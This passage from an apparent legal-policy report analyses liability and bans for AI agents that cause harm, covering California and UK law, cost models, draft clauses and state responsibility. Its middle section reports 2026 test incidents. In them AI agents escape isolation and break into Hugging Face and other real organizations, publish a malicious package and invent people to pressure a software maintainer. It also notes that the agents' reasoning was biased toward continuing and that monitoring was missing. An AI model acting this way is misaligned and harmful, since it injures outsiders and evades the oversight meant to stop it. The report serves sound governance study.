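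The rule is narrow because the defendant keeps every other argument. The text, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The software firm could not argue that the agent did it by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking agent guessing passwords, or that the developer was more to blame. Some defendants will surely present the barred argument as one of the permitted ones.

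AB 316 also leaves open who is responsible, since it covers the developer, the deployer and the user, and the victim still needs a valid claim against one of them. That claim will often rest on an older California rule, described in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Because AB 316 applies to claims by people who have suffered harm, it would probably not help a regulator fine a company for a breach that hurt nobody. A behavior ban enforced by fines should therefore include a similar clause.

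### The UK legal statement

English law has no equivalent statute, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of how the courts would handle such cases. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind the courts, although judges are likely to give it weight.

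The taskforce concludes that existing law is mostly adequate. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its finding that, when a system acts without instruction, it is "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer of an AI system would ...", unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. They are usually not liable when a criminal misuses the system. The taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. When an agent acts by itself, there may be no such person to blame.

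The words "and/or" leave open who answers for the system's behavior, which is the question that matters most to a drafter. The taskforce also thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Together, these conclusions put the software firm in the freight case at greater risk of liability than the developer, because the firm chose a narrow task and could have tested the agent on it.

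The taskforce rejects the employer analogy. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer pays for a wrong for which the employee is also liable, whereas an AI system can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. But some organizations owe duties they can't hand to anyone else. A hospital that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the hospital took every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This is close to strict liability for the deployer, but it applies only in a few relationships, such as those between hospital and patient or employer and worker.

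Several gaps remain. Strict product liability in England generally reaches AI only when it is part of a physical product, so it covers a robot but not the freight agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit. If nobody was at fault, the victim normally bears the loss. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, counts highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions among the most difficult challenges. The statement also doesn't cover public authorities' use of AI. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the law further. That is a large concession, because those are the systems people propose behavior bans for.

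One of its conclusions could discourage safety work. A company that issues software updates to fix dangers may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, so a cautious lawyer might advise against updating. A&O Shearman notes this perverse incentive but expects companies' fear of being sued for *not* updating to outweigh it. A law requiring updates would remove the doubt.

### Could the system bear the duty itself?

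Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system is property under current American law, with no rights or duties, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI legal personhood. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would do the same.

Mukherjee and Chang worry that this leaves nobody liable. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the agents, the user's request was innocent, and the developer can point to the system's many lawful uses. They propose using the system's design as evidence about the people behind it. The system's objectives would help to show what those people intended, its ability to predict outcomes would help to show what they could foresee, and its safeguards would show how much care they took.

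Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would go much further. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Every legally valid action would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace it to an A-corp and then to the owners. An A-corp that broke the law would lose money and computing power. Because almost any goal requires those resources, Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge to take precautions, whether or not they care about the law.

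The proposal addresses a real problem, since holding humans liable deters an agent only as far as those humans can control it. But an A-corp could pay only what it owned. The freight agent's A-corp might hold €10,000 when the break-in cost millions, and its owners would have an incentive to keep its assets low. Roman law similarly limited a master's liability for a business run by a slave, normally to the fund the slave managed, unless the master had ordered the transaction. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, which helps but puts the main duty back on humans.

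The certificates are more useful in the near term than the corporate form. If several companies' agents had worked together on the freight booking, the victim would first have to find out whose agent guessed the password. A law can require agents to be traceable without making them legal persons.

### When one duty is enough and when two are better

Once the law places the duty on humans and companies, it must also specify how many of them should take precautions. The answer depends on how large the harm would be, as an invented example shows.

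Suppose agents built on one model would cause 100 break-ins a year if nobody acted. The developer can retrain the model for €20 million, which prevents 60 of the break-ins. The deployers can install approval steps and monitoring for €100 million in total, which prevents 80 percent of whatever remains. If both act, the developer's fix leaves 40 break-ins, and the deployers' controls reduce those to 8.

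| Who must act | Cost of precautions | Break-ins left | Total cost at €2 million each | Total cost at €5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 100 | €200 million | €500 million |
| Developer only | €20 million | 40 | **€100 million** | €220 million |
| Deployers only | €100 million | 20 | €140 million | €200 million |
| Both | €120 million | 8 | €136 million | **€160 million** |

The total is the cost of the precautions plus the harm from the break-ins that still happen. At €2 million per break-in, the total is lowest when the developer alone bears the duty. After the developer's fix, the deployers' controls would cost €100 million and prevent another 32 break-ins, avoiding €64 million in harm. At €5 million per break-in, they would avoid €160 million, so the controls are worth having. They break even at €3.125 million per break-in, which is €100 million divided by 32.

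The deployers' controls are not worth the money, but only because the developer can prevent many of the same break-ins for less. A court that looked at the deployers alone could miss this and treat the controls as an obvious precaution, since without a fix from the developer they would prevent 80 break-ins and save €160 million even at the lower figure.

The average also doesn't show how costly the worst cases could be. If one of the 40 remaining break-ins shut down a port and cost €200 million while the others cost €2 million each, the average would rise to almost €7 million, and both duties would be worthwhile. A legislature could avoid some of the expense by requiring controls only from deployers whose agents can reach ports, hospitals or banks.

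A direct duty on deployers is more reliable than making the developer pay for all the harm and leaving it to persuade deployers to install the controls. If each break-in costs €5 million, a developer liable for all the harm would gain by paying deployers to install them, since €100 million of controls would save it €160 million. It could negotiate that with five large customers, but probably not with 5,000 small ones, and not at all with strangers who had downloaded its weights.

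Real figures will be much less clear-cut. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI needed "substantial engineering work" to strengthen security for testing and training its models, and paused some internal work on its Astra model until better controls were ready. A regulator would have to count such delays as part of the cost.

### Rewriting the ban as duties on named parties

Britain has already chosen who answers for the way self-driving cars drive. According to the think tank interface, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is liable instead. Parliament specified this in the Act rather than passing a general ban on vehicles driving dangerously and leaving the courts to decide whom it bound.

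The ban on break-ins could become four clauses:

- A developer shall not release a model for use in agents, or run one as an agent itself, until it has trained and tested the model against unauthorized entry. It shall correct the model if it learns of such an entry.
- A deployer shall give an agent only the passwords and network access that its task requires. It shall require a person's approval before the agent enters any system outside an agreed list, and shall keep a log of what the agent does.
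- A user shall not instruct an agent to enter a system without permission, or switch off the approval step.
- A developer or deployer that learns of an unauthorized entry shall stop the agent if it can, and shall tell the system's owner and the regulator within 24 hours.

The duty to keep a log needs its own penalty, since a company with something to hide would prefer not to have a log. Yao and the product bill would both let a court assume that missing records were unfavorable to the company, and the bill would require developers to keep their records for six years. English courts can already draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep relevant information.

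A deployer could comply with an approval requirement by showing the clerk a hundred requests a day, which the clerk would approve without reading. Yao would reserve confirmation for high-risk steps, and would not treat a general permission to "send replies autonomously" as permission to publish false accusations. A drafter could similarly provide that a user's blanket consent does not release the deployer from responsibility.

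The rewritten ban forbids carelessness instead of the result itself, which seriously weakens it as a red line. The agent may still find a way into a rival exporter's files even if the developer trained and tested the model properly, the software firm restricted its access and the clerk asked an innocent question. In that case, nobody has broken the law. The new ban is also harder to enforce, because the rival can see that someone read its files, but only an inspector with access to the developer's records can tell whether the testing was adequate. And the list of precautions will become outdated, perhaps within months, unless a regulator can update it.

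A fifth clause could recover part of the loss by requiring the deployer to compensate the system's owner for any unauthorized entry, whoever was at fault. It would also let the deployer reclaim a share from the developer if the model was defective. The exporter would then have someone to sue, and the deployer would have a reason to do more than the listed minimum. But compensation means little after a harm too large for any company to pay for, such as an engineered pandemic, so for behavior that dangerous the drafter should also forbid the access or the capability that makes it possible.

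## Who was responsible in the AI testing incidents of July 2026

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked or tried to attack outsiders during tests of how well models can hack. All three had left off the filters that normally block misuse, because a filtered model doesn't show its full ability. None had told the agents to attack real companies or people.

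The roles differed in each incident. OpenAI was testing its own models on its own computers. Anthropic was testing its own models in an environment that a contractor had built. AISI, a government body, was testing other companies' models.

### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once. It was testing AI agents on hacking exercises in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped, looked for answers to the exercises and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

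OpenAI controlled the training, the isolation, the monitoring and the decision to stop. It had warning signs before the intrusion into Hugging Face, although the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, called the escape a scenario the developers had not anticipated. OpenAI later disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of the same exercises, and they advised that it did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the intrusion began three days later.

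OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may explain the mistake, but courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge.

Hugging Face controlled only its own servers and knew nothing about the test. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to the test on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July.

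### Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environment

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Out of 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most damaging case, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The three incidents became known in July, but the earliest dated from April. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January.

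The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, lists Anthropic as both developer and deployer in these tests. This is probably right, because the models ran for Anthropic's purposes and without safeguards that only Anthropic could waive. Anthropic also describes the tests as ones it regularly runs before a release, and refers to the instructions as its own. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the scenarios and the environment, and says it routinely runs evaluations for AI developers. It may have been a second deployer, depending on how much authority its contract gave it over the runs.

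The parties' control and knowledge divide roughly like this:

- Anthropic controlled the models, their safeguards and the decision to test, and it could read the records of each run. It told Claude that there was no internet access, and believed this.
- Irregular controlled the environment, including the network and the choice of fictional names. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the internet connection was unintentional and that a background check had missed the real company's domain.
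- The three organizations controlled their own systems and knew nothing about the tests. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The two companies also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular says the models received the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says no prompt specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts could be true, but a court dividing the fault would want to read the prompts.

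Models from OpenAI and Meta also attacked outsiders during tests by Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Since models from three developers, including Anthropic, did this in one contractor's environment, the environment is an obvious possible cause. Anthropic took that view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

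In September Anthropic withdrew that assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic's researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue. When they reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as reckless. Irregular's network gave the models the opportunity, but Anthropic is responsible for part of what they did because of how it trained them.

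### The UK institute's tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Irregular, where the internet connection was an accident, with AISI, where it was deliberate. AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and such an attacker would have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find protected data on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

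AISI chose the task, opened the internet connection and had the filters switched off. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody watched the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models and trusted AISI to run them without filters, but they did not control the runs.

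There is also some reason to consider the developer's responsibility. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did not misbehave in 44 runs. AISI set the conditions for all of them, so the model evidently made a difference. It is hard to say how much, because most of the actions came from one long episode and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one.

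On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a closer study. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

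The replays are better evidence against the developer than the original runs, because every model started from the same place. But that place was partway through an episode that had already gone wrong, so 83 percent is not the rate at which a fresh run would end in an attack. They also don't excuse AISI, which supplied the internet connection and no live supervision. (Whether Britain answers to other states for what its institute's agents did is a matter for international law.)

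### Applying the three bans

Suppose these three rules had been in force, each enforceable in every country involved:

- Capability ban: nobody may make or hold a model that can break into secured computer systems by itself.
- Behavior ban: no AI system may enter a computer system, or try to, without the owner's permission.
- Use ban: nobody may use AI for the purpose of breaking into a computer system without the owner's permission.

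| Event | In breach of the capability ban | In breach of the behavior ban | In breach of the use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | OpenAI, in whichever role the ban binds | Nobody |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic; Irregular too if it was a deployer and the ban binds deployers | Nobody |
| AISI's tests | Anthropic and OpenAI; AISI only if it held copies of the models | Anthropic and OpenAI if the ban binds developers, AISI if it binds deployers | Nobody |

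Under the capability ban, the breach happened during training, and the incidents are only evidence of it. The evidence against OpenAI is strong because its agents found and used previously unknown flaws. Claude's break-ins needed only basic techniques, and Irregular says that most leading models could have carried out the one it examined. If the ban applied only to models that can discover new flaws, those break-ins would not prove a breach. A capability ban would need an exception for testing, because otherwise a developer could not lawfully check whether it had broken the ban.

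The division of roles matters most for the behavior ban. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so a ban binding either role would cover it. In AISI's case, a ban binding deployers would put the government institute in breach, while one binding developers would put two American companies in breach. The words "or try to" also matter, because AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts. Inventing people to deceive a maintainer would violate a ban on deception, but not a ban on entering computer systems.

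If legislators had instead adopted the four clauses suggested for the freight agent, AISI would have had trouble with the deployer's clause, which allows only the network access that a task requires. AISI wanted the agents to download tools, which did not require access to the whole internet. Anthropic would have missed the 24-hour reporting deadline, because it identified the three original incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organizations on Monday. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

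Nobody broke the use ban, because each tester meant to measure a model against targets the tester believed were simulated. A tester would break the ban if it learned that an agent was inside a real company's systems and let the agent continue. The OpenAI staff who let the June run continue would probably also have complied, because the activity they had seen was inside OpenAI's own network. A drafter should keep the words "without the owner's permission", because a ban on any use of AI for hacking would outlaw the tests.

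### Why a criminal case would be difficult

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". In practice, the victim of an agent has to show that the company itself was at fault.

Criminal fault is even harder to establish. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a prosecution would probably fail because the company would have to have been at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, defines recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their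 limits twice in the weeks before the intrusion, so a prosecutor would have at least some argument under that definition.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are more optimistic than Calo about a prosecution. *AI Gone Rogue*, their alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr, cites a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, that punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They think running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some link to outside networks could amount to recklessness. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers, and a civil case over a Porsche software update that allegedly damaged a car.

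This theory faces a problem because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche allegedly meant to send its update to the car. But OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its agents out of other people's computers. A prosecutor would need to attribute the agents' intentions to OpenAI, and no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

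British law has a similar gap. The basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorized access, as Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system is a crime. Mishcon de Reya wrote about OpenAI before AISI's incident came to light, but the reasoning would help AISI's staff just as much.

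### The case for negligence

A civil claim is more promising. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out, while others would ask whether the company was negligent.

Hugging Face would have a good negligence claim against OpenAI, largely because OpenAI has published much of the evidence. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to these tests. It says the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved the monitors by then, so its lawyers could argue that the July version might have missed the signs. They would have more trouble explaining why testing resumed two days after responders found a compromised internal service.

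Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the break-in showed a company cutting corners more than a machine going rogue. OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and exposed a third party to harm, with "no clear liability" for doing so. "No clear liability" seems too strong for a civil claim now that OpenAI has published its technical report, which came out a month after Klonick wrote.

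The organizations that Claude broke into could sue Anthropic, Irregular or both. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible in an investigation, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from asking a court to make Irregular pay a share of any damages.

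AISI was arguably as careless as the companies, but a negligence claim against it would probably fail because the claimant would have to prove a loss. The software maintainer spotted the malicious code, and a few wasted hours are unlikely to be enough. A regulator enforcing a behavior ban would not need to prove a loss, which is one reason to have such a ban.

### What happened afterward

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in early August that the company would not take legal action "at this time" and called for changes to American law. California's attorney general sued instead, and the case is still undecided. Public enforcement matters because a victim that does business with the AI industry may have good reasons not to sue a leading developer.

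Prosecutors appear to have filed no criminal charges by early December 2026, although an executive order in June had directed the US attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. In mid-August The Record found it unclear whether any police force or regulator had opened an investigation. Nobody appears to have sued Anthropic, Irregular or AISI over these events either.

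In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. These duties would fall on OpenAI and probably Anthropic, but not on AISI, which is not a company. Klonick objects that a kill switch would do little about badly built test environments, and would prefer independent audits, incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders.

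Most of the changes made have been voluntary. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without filters. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's incident. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to conduct its own investigation.

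### Foreseeability after the first disclosure

Calo expects that OpenAI will be able to cite the lack of precedent, but thinks later defendants will not. He says that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Mishcon de Reya reached the same conclusion two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

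AISI was the first in that position. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, the same day AISI published its own finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, after finding suspicious records in its review. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, while they still had open internet access. AISI could reply that it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people. That is true but probably not enough, because harm of this general kind was foreseeable by then.

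Anthropic can more plausibly say it was surprised, because its incidents mostly happened before the public warnings. However, the January and April intrusions were in its own records for months before anyone looked. A claimant would argue that Anthropic should have known about them, and that reading the January record properly would have prevented the later ones. OpenAI can't rely much on surprise either, given what its staff saw in May and June.

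The October studies leave deployers with fewer excuses. Anyone who now runs Mythos 5 without filters has notice of how it behaved, and AISI's replays suggest that telling the model a target is real will not reliably stop it. Instructions do work on some models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorized. But a deployer that can restrict the network would be unwise to depend on instructions instead. The problem also extends beyond Mythos 5, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

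All this makes it easier to show that somebody should have taken care, but the same public record puts developers, contractors and government testers equally on notice. Anthropic and Irregular each thought that internet access was off, and apparently neither had made sure. The contract for a test should therefore name who checks the network before the run, who monitors the run and who has the authority to stop it.

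## When private or machine conduct counts as the state's own act

The law of state responsibility determines whether one country has wronged another, even when a contract divides the blame for a failed test between a developer and a tester. Its main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat their rules on attribution as binding custom. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN survey that found 163 cases referring to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016.

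A state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations under international law. Either condition can be met without the other. When customs officers lawfully search a ship, the search is the state's act but breaches no obligation. When a gang burns down a foreign embassy, it causes the damage that the law protects embassies from, but the gang's act is not the state's. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that a state can be responsible even if nobody suffers damage. Bad intent isn't normally necessary either.

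By default, private conduct does not count as the state's own. A company doesn't act for a country merely because it has its headquarters there, pays taxes there or employs its citizens.

### The Articles as a sequence of questions

Articles 4 to 11 set out when conduct counts as the state's. Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and town councils, whatever their rank or function. Domestic law usually shows which bodies are organs, but a state can't escape responsibility by failing to name one in its law. A group with no official status also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. As an example, Chen and colleagues imagine a team of officials and private security experts that a government sets up for a cyber emergency and keeps under its full authority.

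Under Article 5, the conduct of an actor that isn't a state organ counts as the state's own if the law has given the actor public authority and it is using that authority. Examples include a private firm that a government has hired for national cyber defense and an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The state isn't responsible for the firm's private business, such as selling antivirus software to other companies. Lawyers have never settled exactly what counts as governmental authority. Surveillance for the police plainly does, but testing an AI model for dangerous abilities might not.

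Under Article 7, what state organs and bodies with public authority do in an official capacity counts as the state's act, even if they exceed their orders or disobey instructions. A military officer who uses official equipment to shut down a neighboring country's power grid without permission has therefore acted for the state, while an officer who robs an online bank for personal profit has not.

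Article 8 covers everyone else who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions don't have to be detailed, but they have to cover the specific operation, and the state isn't responsible if the private party goes beyond them. Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state leads without giving express orders. Control is the most disputed of the three. A state doesn't meet any of these tests just by encouraging hackers, sheltering them or giving them money and tools.

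A state can also make private conduct its own afterward, under Article 11, if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it. In November 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became so once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. Approval without that kind of commitment doesn't suffice. (Articles 9 and 10 cover people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed and rebels who become the government. Neither is likely to matter for an AI ban.)

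### Effective control and overall control

The ICJ set the test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who fought the Nicaraguan government and abused civilians. The Court held that this support did not make the abuses American acts, which would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan ports, because the people who laid them worked for an American agency under its agents' supervision.

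In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ applied the same test to the Bosnian Serb army's massacre of thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The government in Belgrade had supplied the army with money and equipment and paid some of its officers. The Court found that the army had kept some independence, so it was not an organ of Serbia, and that nobody had proved that Serbia instructed or controlled the massacre. The genocide was therefore not Serbia's act, although Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent it.

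The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had proposed a looser test in its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely Belgrade was tied to the Bosnian Serb forces. They held that a state has "overall control" of an organized armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its activities, even if it doesn't control each operation. In 2007 the ICJ accepted that this test might be suitable for classifying wars, but rejected it for state responsibility because it would make states responsible for too much.

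Chen and colleagues find that effective control is still the majority view, and that the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed it for cyber operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports overall control for organized groups. Some scholars want this looser test for cyberattacks because governments can deliberately keep their involvement below the level of effective control. State practice may eventually create such a rule, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say it has. They also doubt that the looser test would help much against loose groups of hackers, which may not be organized enough to qualify.

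An AI laboratory is organized, but it isn't an armed group. Under the present rule, a government that funded a laboratory and helped plan its research would not be responsible for a training run that no official had ordered. It could be responsible if courts extended the overall control test to companies.

### A private laboratory, a contractor and an undirected agent

Suppose a treaty forbids its members to train a model that can break into secured computers by itself, and a private laboratory in a member state trains one. The laboratory is not an organ of the state, and no law has given it public authority, so attribution depends on Article 8. Tax breaks, cheap electricity and general defense contracts don't amount to effective control, since even the far more direct help given to the contras did not. The state would meet the test if a ministry commissioned a model with this ability and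 supervised its training, but not if the ministry only bought an office assistant from the laboratory.

The International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles treats even state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. Attribution is easy only when the government trains the model itself. Boutin points out that when a state develops or buys a system, that is already an act of the state, so the state can be in breach before anyone uses the system. A government that seized a finished model from a company would not automatically be responsible for the earlier training, but if the treaty also banned holding such a model, the government would breach it by keeping the model.

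As long as private companies do most of the training, violations of a capability ban will rarely be attributable to a state. States would therefore seldom breach a treaty that relied on attribution alone, even if forbidden models became common.

Use bans are different because they often apply to government agencies. If police officers run banned facial recognition on a crowd, their use is the state's act under Article 4.

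Suppose instead that an interior ministry hires a contractor to identify the people at a protest. If a statute gives the contractor surveillance powers, Article 5 applies. If the contractor has no such powers and simply acts on the ministry's instructions, Article 8 applies. In both cases the state has broken the ban. Now suppose the contractor also compiles, on its own initiative, a list of everyone who visited a nearby mosque. Under Articles 5 and 7 the state answers for that list too, provided the contractor was using its public powers. Under Article 8 it normally doesn't, because the contractor went beyond its instructions. A government that expects its contractor to overstep therefore has a reason to avoid giving it formal powers.

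A behavior ban raises a new problem when the AI agent works for a state. When the exporter's freight agent guessed a rival's password, no state answered for the break-in as its own act, because the exporter, the software firm and the developer were all private. If a human clerk in a ministry's purchasing office had guessed the password to get the ministry a better price, Article 7 would make the break-in the state's act even though nobody had authorized it. The same may not hold for an AI agent in that office, because the Commission's commentary requires every act of a state to include "some action or omission" by humans.

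### Whose act is a machine's act?

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests are a good case for comparing the competing answers. The institute is a government body and therefore an organ of the British state, but none of its staff told the agents to act against outsiders.

When a company runs an AI agent, the agent's conduct isn't the state's own act, because private conduct isn't the state's whether a human or a machine carries it out. When a government runs the agent, it can be. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is therefore too broad when it says that AI agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state," which would mean that what the agents did to outsiders was not Britain's act. The article adds that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, but foreseeability matters when a state has a duty to prevent harm and isn't a condition of attribution.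 The article also accepts that international law forbids states to use AI agents against other states' sovereignty, which assumes that at least some of what an agent does can count against the state using it. Even if the agents' acts were attributable to no one, Britain would still be responsible for its own acts, which include the decisions by the institute's staff to open the internet connection and to arrange for the models to run without their usual filters.

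Boutin builds on such decisions. She infers from the Commission's references to human beings that human conduct attributable to the state must have helped cause the breach, and she looks for the person whose conduct did so. If a soldier uses image-recognition software as an aid but can also see the target, that person is the soldier. If an air-defense system fires by itself once switched on, the operator has almost no time to intervene, so the relevant decision is that of the people who chose to deploy the system and set its limits. The same may be true when an officer approves targets recommended by software but can't realistically check them.

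On this reasoning, Britain is responsible for the tests. The staff chose the task and the conditions, and the agents could not have reached anyone outside without the open connection.

Boutin sees a difficulty only with possible future systems so independent that their acts have no real link to a human decision. Lawyers could say that such a system acts under the state's direction or control, within Article 8. She would rather keep the focus on humans, and is wary of this solution because it treats a machine as an independent agent and so lends support to giving it legal personality.

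Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the search for a causal link. She relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules and who held that attribution is a legal operation, not a finding about natural causes. For Gaeta, attribution depends on whether the people involved were performing a function of the state. If soldiers use a weapon, the attack is the state's act, whatever the weapon then does. She also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy an automatic air-defense system is a close enough link, the decision to deploy a fully independent system should be too. Article 7 covers only organs and bodies with public authority, so it could not apply to a system that fell under Article 8, although Boutin suggests it might.

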